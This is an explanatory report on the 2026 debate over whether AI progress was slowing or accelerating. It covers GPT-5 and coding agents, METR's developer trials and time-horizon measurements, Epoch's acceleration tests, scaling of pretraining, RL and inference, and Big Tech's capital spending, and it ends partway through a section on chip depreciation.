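# The 2026 argument over whether AI progress is slowing or accelerating

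## GPT-5, the coding agents and the measured pace of progress

Opinion about the speed of AI progress changed twice between August 2025 and early 2026. In August OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5, and many commentators took its modest gains as a sign that progress had stalled. In November its rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and within weeks many programmers were reporting that AI could now carry out whole software projects. The releases were less than four months apart, a short time for progress to stall and then speed up, and much of the argument in 2026 was about whether it had done either.

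The argument is about large language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, often as judged by an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference and, like training, it uses compute (computing power, counted in arithmetic operations). A reasoning model has learned through RL to write out long intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more compute during inference on hard questions. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human help.

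### The case that progress had stalled

OpenAI had set high expectations for GPT-5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. At launch, the model still made elementary mistakes, and the "router" that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer was faulty. Thousands of users petitioned OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, an older model they preferred.

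In *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the disappointment over GPT-5 confirmed an old criticism. GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, a rival model released a month earlier, and did worse on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. It also failed in familiar ways, such as losing track of the rules of chess. Marcus attributed these failures to distribution shift, meaning that models cope badly with problems unlike those in their training data. He cited a new Arizona State University study in which step-by-step reasoning broke down when problems differed from the training examples. If he is right, making models bigger will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work.

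Cal Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because OpenAI enlarged the models and the text they were pretrained on. In his account, that approach began to yield less some time after GPT-4, and companies turned to post-training, which refines a model that has already been pretrained. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He argued that post-training raised scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, without making the models much more useful.

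The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that the critics were comparing GPT-5 with competitors a few months old, while they remembered GPT-4 in comparison with technology from years before. Some of the benchmarks they relied on also left little room for improvement. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 solved 0%, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93%. GPT-5 could improve on GPT-4 by at most 33 points, so its gain looks small beside GPT-4's. On SWE-Bench Verified, a harder test built from real software problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

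The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, granted that OpenAI had botched the launch and that GPT-5 was only a small step up from the company's previous models. He argued that the step was small because GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 had already delivered most of the improvement since GPT-4. He added that many users had judged GPT-5 by its fast default version when they should have tried the reasoning version. Mowshowitz quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI could have built another giant model but lacked the chips to serve it to everyone who would want it, so the company aimed for one that was cheap to run. That remark considerably weakens Marcus's inference, because a model built to be cheap to run is poor evidence about what a much larger one would have done.

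Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called AGI overhyped. Lovely worried that the false belief that AI progress had stalled was already shaping policy, including the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Mowshowitz shared the worry but thought the administration had settled on its policy well before it could cite GPT-5 in support.

### The coding agents

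Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, became the best-known convert. Coacci (2025) reported in Fortune that in October 2025 he described AI agents as "just not working" and expected fixing them to take about a decade. On 26 December he wrote that someone had handed programmers a "powerful alien tool" with no manual. *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape* (Weichart, 2026) reproduces the post and a follow-up in which he added that the tool sometimes misfires. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. In a later post, which Willison (2026) collected, he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December".

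The reversal was less complete than it sounds, because Karpathy's statements are consistent with each other. In October, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Karpathy was using a strict definition of an agent, something like an employee or intern whom one might hire. The tool Karpathy praised in December still needed his supervision, and in January, The Decoder reported, he complained that it made subtle conceptual errors like those of "sloppy junior developers".

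Karpathy was not alone, though. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes tens of thousands of programmers trying Opus 4.5 through Claude Code that December and concluding that agents were now good. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found no breakthrough behind the improvement. As far as he could tell, nobody had solved any of the problems that sceptics had named as obstacles, such as getting a model to keep learning after its training. He attributes the change to more data and compute, which lowered the chance of a mistake at each step until delegating a well-specified task took less time than doing it.

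Smooth progress can feel like a sudden change when jobs have many steps. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs. At 99.5% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so these figures are only an illustration, but the same effect could leave users unimpressed by one improvement and amazed by the next one of similar size.

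### What happened when METR timed programmers

Users' reports deserve some suspicion, because the best experiment on the subject had shown that programmers badly misjudged their own speed. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the results for 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

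The result applies to expert programmers working in large codebases they knew very well, using the tools of early 2025 (mostly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet). Becker and colleagues said it did not show that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail to help in the same setting. The gap of nearly 40 points between the effect the developers believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect will probably hold up longer.

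METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had concluded that the design no longer worked (METR, 2026). A growing share of developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

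The raw results pointed to a modest gain. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those for which developers expected AI to help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, gives this some support. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

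METR's *Progress Report* (2026) went further and described "material acceleration" from recent models. The trial data alone don't support a claim that strong. The refusals are also evidence, since people were turning down paid work to avoid giving up their tools. But they are evidence of what developers believed, and developers in the first trial were wrong about the direction of the effect.

Surveys have the same problem. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Using AI for low-value tasks can raise speed more than value. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR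 could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

Measuring output avoids the problem of memory but has other problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Agents were probably speeding up programmers by 2026, but nobody had a trustworthy figure for how much.

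### The time horizon

METR's other approach is to test the models directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model will probably succeed half the time. METR gives each model a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task, the fitted chance of success is

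p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; agents usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come mostly from skilled contractors who were new to the task, so someone who already knew the codebase could often finish faster.

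In January 2026 METR published a revision called Time Horizon 1.1. It enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though people had been timed on only five of those. The revised horizon was 214 minutes for GPT-5 (95% interval 117 to 480) and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 (170 to 729). The estimate for Opus 4.5 is about 50% higher, but the intervals mostly overlap.

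The trend across many models is more reliable than any single measurement. METR expresses the trend as a doubling time, and a doubling time of *d* days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
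| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three periods end with the latest models METR had tested, so the ones that start later show the more recent pace. The 196-day figure for the new version uses the old scores of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. Part of the acceleration comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. But the doubling time also shortens under the original tasks, from 196 days to 109, so the acceleration is not just a result of the new tasks. Its size is less certain, because a rate fitted only to models since 2024 rests on few data points, and yearly rates of 7-fold and 17-fold are far apart.

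The measurements soon reached their upper limit. In March METR (2026) described a correction to its curve-fitting that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and named the choice of tasks as the largest remaining source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set and about 7 on the tasks METR had kept private. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so these tasks could no longer reliably show whether the curve was flattening.

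### Epoch's test for acceleration

A single measure of programming skill might speed up for reasons specific to that measure. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, looked for acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score; the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate; an index built from several mathematics benchmarks; and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

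Epoch fitted eight curves to each. One was a single straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed one bend, placed wherever it best fitted the data. The other five steepened with time, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. More flexible curves usually fit past data better, so Epoch scored each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. It fitted the curve to results up to a certain date, compared its predictions with the results of the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

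The pair of lines predicted best overall across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, and the single straight line was beaten on all three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models (the reasons are discussed under the returns from RL and inference). Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well on particular measures, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its shape. It also dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, about a year before the disappointment over GPT-5.

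WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit its results best. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their RL at conditions like these. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change with much confidence.

The exception matters because the three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. A computer can check a numerical answer or run a program's tests, so a company can train a model on millions of such problems and reinforce whatever works. That is much harder to do for a business strategy or a legal argument. Companies had also made coding a priority, partly because it sells and partly because it helps them build the next model. The evidence therefore fits Newport's picture of narrow gains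 from post-training better than his suggestion that progress had faltered, since such training may have produced the acceleration but confined it to fields where answers are easy to check.

OpenAI's GDPval, which tests well-specified work tasks from 44 occupations, provides some evidence of wider improvement. According to Wiblin, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time when the test appeared in September 2025, and by mid-2026 graders preferred the human's work to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in fewer than 5% of cases. However, the original graders were people and the later ones were AI systems, and the test covers well-specified tasks rather than whole jobs.

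### Was GPT-5 below trend?

The broad measures do not show progress slowing with GPT-5. Lovely conceded a "relative slowdown" because METR's original time-horizon estimates rose 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (nine seconds to five minutes) but only 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (five minutes to two hours and 17 minutes). Even this concession was unnecessary, because the first step took 34 months and the second took 29. The estimates doubled every 6.7 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 6.1 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In the same summer that articles declared progress over, METR (2025) observed that capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. In November, METR found that the next OpenAI model it tested, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. Looking back, Wiblin calls GPT-5 "bang on" the existing trend.

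Comparing GPT-5 with models a few months older, as the critics did, gives much the same result. Under Time Horizon 1.1, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 121 minutes, and GPT-5 scored 214 in August. At that pace the horizon would double in about 137 days, close to the 131-day average since 2023. Progress from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was slower, at about 188 days per doubling. GPT-5, the release that persuaded people of a stall, was if anything a larger step than Opus 4.5, though METR's intervals are too wide to make the difference reliable.

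Marcus was right that GPT-5 was not a leap over its immediate rivals, and it trailed one of them on ARC-AGI-2. But he and Newport had no evidence that the rate of improvement had dropped. For work that computers can't easily check, nobody had a comparable trend line in 2025 against which to judge GPT-5.

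## Returns from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A company can speed up AI progress for a while by increasing its spending faster, so the acceleration that Epoch AI measured may not last. It can put the extra compute into pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) or inference. By 2025 many observers believed that more pretraining no longer brought worthwhile gains. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that RL would soon become too expensive to scale as well, and that further gains would have to come from longer, more expensive answers.

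### Scaling laws and the stall in pretraining

Researchers judge pretraining by its loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute it. The model reads text it has not trained on and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

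A scaling law relates the loss *L* to the training compute *C*:

L = a / C^b

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to real training runs. Many versions add a constant for the error that no model could remove. Multiplying compute by ten divides the loss by 10^b from any starting point, so equal percentage cuts in loss require equal multiples of compute. If *b* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. If the first tenfold increase raises the cost to $1 million, the fourth raises it to $1 billion.

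According to Ord, each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* in October 2025 that this growth had "stalled out". Newport had given much the same account of OpenAI that summer.

OpenAI's records later partly supported them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, though it was released almost three years later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR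 fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

The flat years could mean that extra compute no longer improved predictions, or that OpenAI hadn't managed to use much extra compute. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favours the second explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of research all at once. In that case, some of the sudden improvement came from catching up, and OpenAI can't repeat that part. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted the test sample was small.

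OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, which cannot show how much each extra unit of compute reduced the loss. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Still, the later models leave little doubt that pretraining could produce further large improvements after the stall at OpenAI, which was real but temporary.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

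In his October article, Ord separates two effects of RL on a reasoning model. It can improve the model's answers at a given length, and it can teach the model to write much longer answers. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. He plotted the trend in the newer model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, and used it to estimate what the model would score with as few tokens as the older one. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the direct benefit of RL. The rest of the gain came from writing more, up to 30 times more in one case.

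| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This is one pair of models from one company. RL also accounts for part of the results in the last two columns, since it taught the model to use the extra length.

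In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord next asked how much a developer would gain by doing more RL. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both showed scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute.

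Ord reads the RL line as half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Raising the score from 20% to 80% took 100 times as much inference compute, and would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The rounded scores would strictly give a figure nearer 4,000, but a later OpenAI chart of o1 and its successor o3 supports 10,000. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute.

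Ord also checked the rule against finished models. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times more RL than o1, and o3 could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens, but this is weaker evidence because Ord did not know how much RL GPT-5 had received and assumed another tenfold increase.

If RL scales so poorly, why did it look like such a bargain? Ord's answer is that developers started with very little of it. Let *r* be the compute spent on RL divided by the compute spent on pretraining. A tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training compute by

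(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute before the increase | Total before, in units of pretraining | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| Equal to pretraining | 2 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| Ten times pretraining | 11 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

When a developer spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning (RL) as on pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds about 9% to the total training cost. Once spending on the two is equal, the same increase raises the total to 5.5 times that of the previous model. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected "another jump or two" in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap.

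Ord also estimated that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more RL training, which no company could afford.

That figure is the weakest part of Ord's argument. He started from two earlier studies, one of them about board games, which suggested that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. He then doubled the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, to convert inference compute into RL compute. Because both steps work in powers of ten, a small error in either one could change the figure a lot.

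### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this but calls the data thin, because Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on one company's charts. Better methods can also change the slope. In one RL study, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale. If a similar improvement held for the largest models, RL would scale about as well as inference does on Ord's charts. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was such a small part of the total cost.

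According to the reply, too, RL's gains come largely from longer answers. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user, but pays for each answer separately. If training costs $1 billion and the model answers ten billion questions, training costs 10 cents a question, or 5 cents if the number of questions doubles. An answer that needs 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much, however many customers there are. Ord considered this a serious burden because the large companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them.

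Epoch objects that the cost of inference falls quickly. Developers can train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or fivefold at a yearly rate. Epoch roughly estimates that, across AI in general, the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

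These savings matter even on Ord's figures. If using 100 times more inference raises a test score by 60 points, and the cost of reaching a given score falls 5 to 10 times a year, someone whose spending stays the same would gain roughly 20 to 30 points a year. But Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the real fall in cost may be slower.

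### What agents cost compared with people

In December 2025 Ord estimated the hourly cost of coding agents from a METR chart, which showed the time horizon each model reached at different limits on spending per task. For each model, Ord took the spending limit where the curve levelled off and divided it by the time horizon at that point. By this measure o3 cost $350 for each hour of human work it replaced, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. If that continued, the time-horizon trend would describe work that AI could do but nobody would pay for.

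Anders Cairns Woodruff, whose reanalysis Wiblin cites, used METR's data on individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. For tasks that each model had completed near its time horizon, he divided the cost of the AI by the cost of a person doing the same work. The ratio was typically about 3% and had not risen from one generation of models to the next. He then counted a run as a success only if it stayed under a spending cap. The time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether he set the cap at a quarter or one thirty-second of the human cost.

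The two methods disagree because a model's time horizon depends partly on tasks much longer than the horizon. In Woodruff's example, GPT-5's horizon of about 1.6 hours relied on successes at four-hour tasks, so the spending limit had to cover those. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range required a limit above $10. METR had also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an unusually expensive model, and Ord himself suspected that these estimates were too high.

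Woodruff's method has a bias in the other direction. Models are most likely to succeed on tasks that are cheap for them, so leaving out failed runs excludes many of the expensive tasks. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of an average task of that length. When he included failed runs, the costs of o1 and o3 rose noticeably, but cost still showed no upward trend across models. His finding about the trend is more reliable than the 3% figure, which also leaves out the time people spend checking the work.

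Woodruff's result is compatible with Ord's broader point about inference. If AI costs a constant fraction of what human labour costs for the same task, a task that takes a human twice as long also costs twice as much to run with AI. The cost of running the longest tasks AI can do can therefore rise steeply without AI becoming more expensive relative to human labour.

### Claude Mythos and the size of models

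Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced two months after Opus 4.6, tested whether larger models still produced worthwhile gains. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Mythos made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Outside estimates that converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale put it roughly on trend. Mythos cost about five times more to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger. Price is an imperfect guide to size, since a company can also charge more for a product in short supply.

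Todd thought the most likely explanations were an unusually large increase in training compute or luck, including the possibility that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. If scale was the cause, pretraining was still improving models, but the scaling law implies a one-time jump, and another gain of the same kind would need another fivefold increase. In July Wiblin described this pattern, saying that capabilities jumped with Mythos and then resumed improving at about the earlier pace.

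Evidence from November complicates that reading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's research was moving and included scores from unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter dprkay replotted the scores and found that a single jump did not explain them, but a jump followed by progress 1.63 times faster than before fitted well. The result is tentative because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and dprkay had to guess which of the unnamed models belonged to the Mythos family.

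RL may partly explain the faster pace. In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI did. That would fit Ord's forecast of another jump or two before RL became expensive.

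### Anthropic's statement on training compute

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

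backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit of 10^26 operations covers RL as well as pretraining. Ord had put the pretraining of leading models at around 10^25 operations in 2025. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than ten times that amount, whereas each early GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Kaplan's wording allows for Mythos to have been an exception, so it doesn't rule out a larger model as the cause of Mythos's jump.

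Kaplan also compared pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two had almost the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5, which had much better pretraining but was not a reasoning model, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. In this period, RL and longer answers raised scores more than pretraining did, though pretraining clearly helped.

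"Algorithmic progress" here covers anything that gets more ability out of the same compute, and estimates of it vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found that developers needed about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the figure at 16 to 60 times for models catching up with a level others had already reached. Much of the gain may come from better data. In small-scale experiments, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data made pretraining 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient.

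Algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so a developer needs compute to benefit from them. Researchers also need compute to find these improvements. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute Anthropic probably gave its researchers for experiments. A company with modest final training runs may still depend on a rapidly growing supply of chips.

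Even so, Kaplan's statement weakens the case that progress would slow once RL became expensive. Ord's calculation assumes that training methods stay as they were in 2024 and 2025. At Epoch's rate of sixfold a year, better methods alone would, in a little over two and a half years, match the effect of a hundredfold increase in training compute, which used to be the step between GPT generations.

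## Whether AI spending could be sustained

Better methods get more out of each chip, but companies still have to buy the chips, and by 2026 they were spending so much that many people called AI a bubble. The word combined two claims, either of which can be true without the other: that AI wasn't improving much, and that investors had paid too much for it.

A technology can improve quickly and still ruin its investors if they paid prices that assumed even faster growth, or if competition passes the benefit on to customers. In January, the venture capitalist Venky Ganesan predicted in Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* that US economic growth would rise by more than a percentage point, but also that aggressive AI spending could bankrupt major companies. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that a better model doesn't automate a job at once, because people first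 have to build software around it. Revenue can therefore lag behind improvements in the models, while companies still have to pay interest and rent on schedule.

If models stopped improving, developers could stop paying to train new ones and keep selling those they had. Investors who had bought in at low prices might earn good returns.

Share prices are a poor gauge of technical progress. In February 2026, software companies' shares fell because investors feared that AI agents would work well enough to replace the companies' products.

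### What the four largest spenders planned

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them. In February Amazon (2026) said it expected to invest about $200 billion during the year, after buying $131.8 billion of property and equipment in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $175–185 billion, up from $91.4 billion. Meta gave a range of $115–135 billion. The table shows how these plans changed, using figures from *Follow the CAPEX* by the technology blogger Charles Fitzgerald (2026), including his own estimate of Microsoft's plan in January.

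| Company | Plan for 2026, early in the year | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the October total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to reach a combined trillion dollars.

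Capex is only a rough guide to growth in compute. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites as well as AI data centres. When Amazon added $20 billion to its plan in July, it blamed higher memory prices, Fortune (2026) reported, so the increase may have bought no extra compute. Microsoft made its cut in October because outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late, not because it had lost enthusiasm.

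### Cash, debt and other promises

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Together, they were still paying for their data centres out of their own businesses, but only just. The 12-month total had fallen by $88 billion over the last quarter, and another fall that size would take it below zero.

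Some companies were already spending more cash than their operations generated. Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over the year to September. Alphabet's third-quarter capex was 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). A European Commission fine and a build-up of inventory also contributed to the shortfall. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of stock.

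Borrowing is only part of what these companies owe. Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Meta is paying a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects, leaving others to pay about $33 billion. It will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029. Much like a loan repayment, this rent is a fixed cost that Meta will owe whether or not its AI products succeed.

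Still, the largest companies could cut their spending substantially without stopping it. If Amazon had limited its capex over that year to the cash its operations generated, it would have spent about $168 billion instead of $211 billion. That would have been 20% less, but still well above its spending in 2025. AI developers that rely on outside investors have much less room to cut back.

### How long chips keep their value

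Alphabet could report a $26.2 billion profit in a quarter when it ran short of cash because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. This is called depreciation, and reported profit depends heavily on how long the equipment is assumed to last. If companies buy $600 billion of chips and write them off evenly, they record an expense of $100 billion a year over six years, or $200 billion a year over three. The cash is spent either way, but a company that assumes six years when the chips last three will report profits that are too high now and take a loss later.

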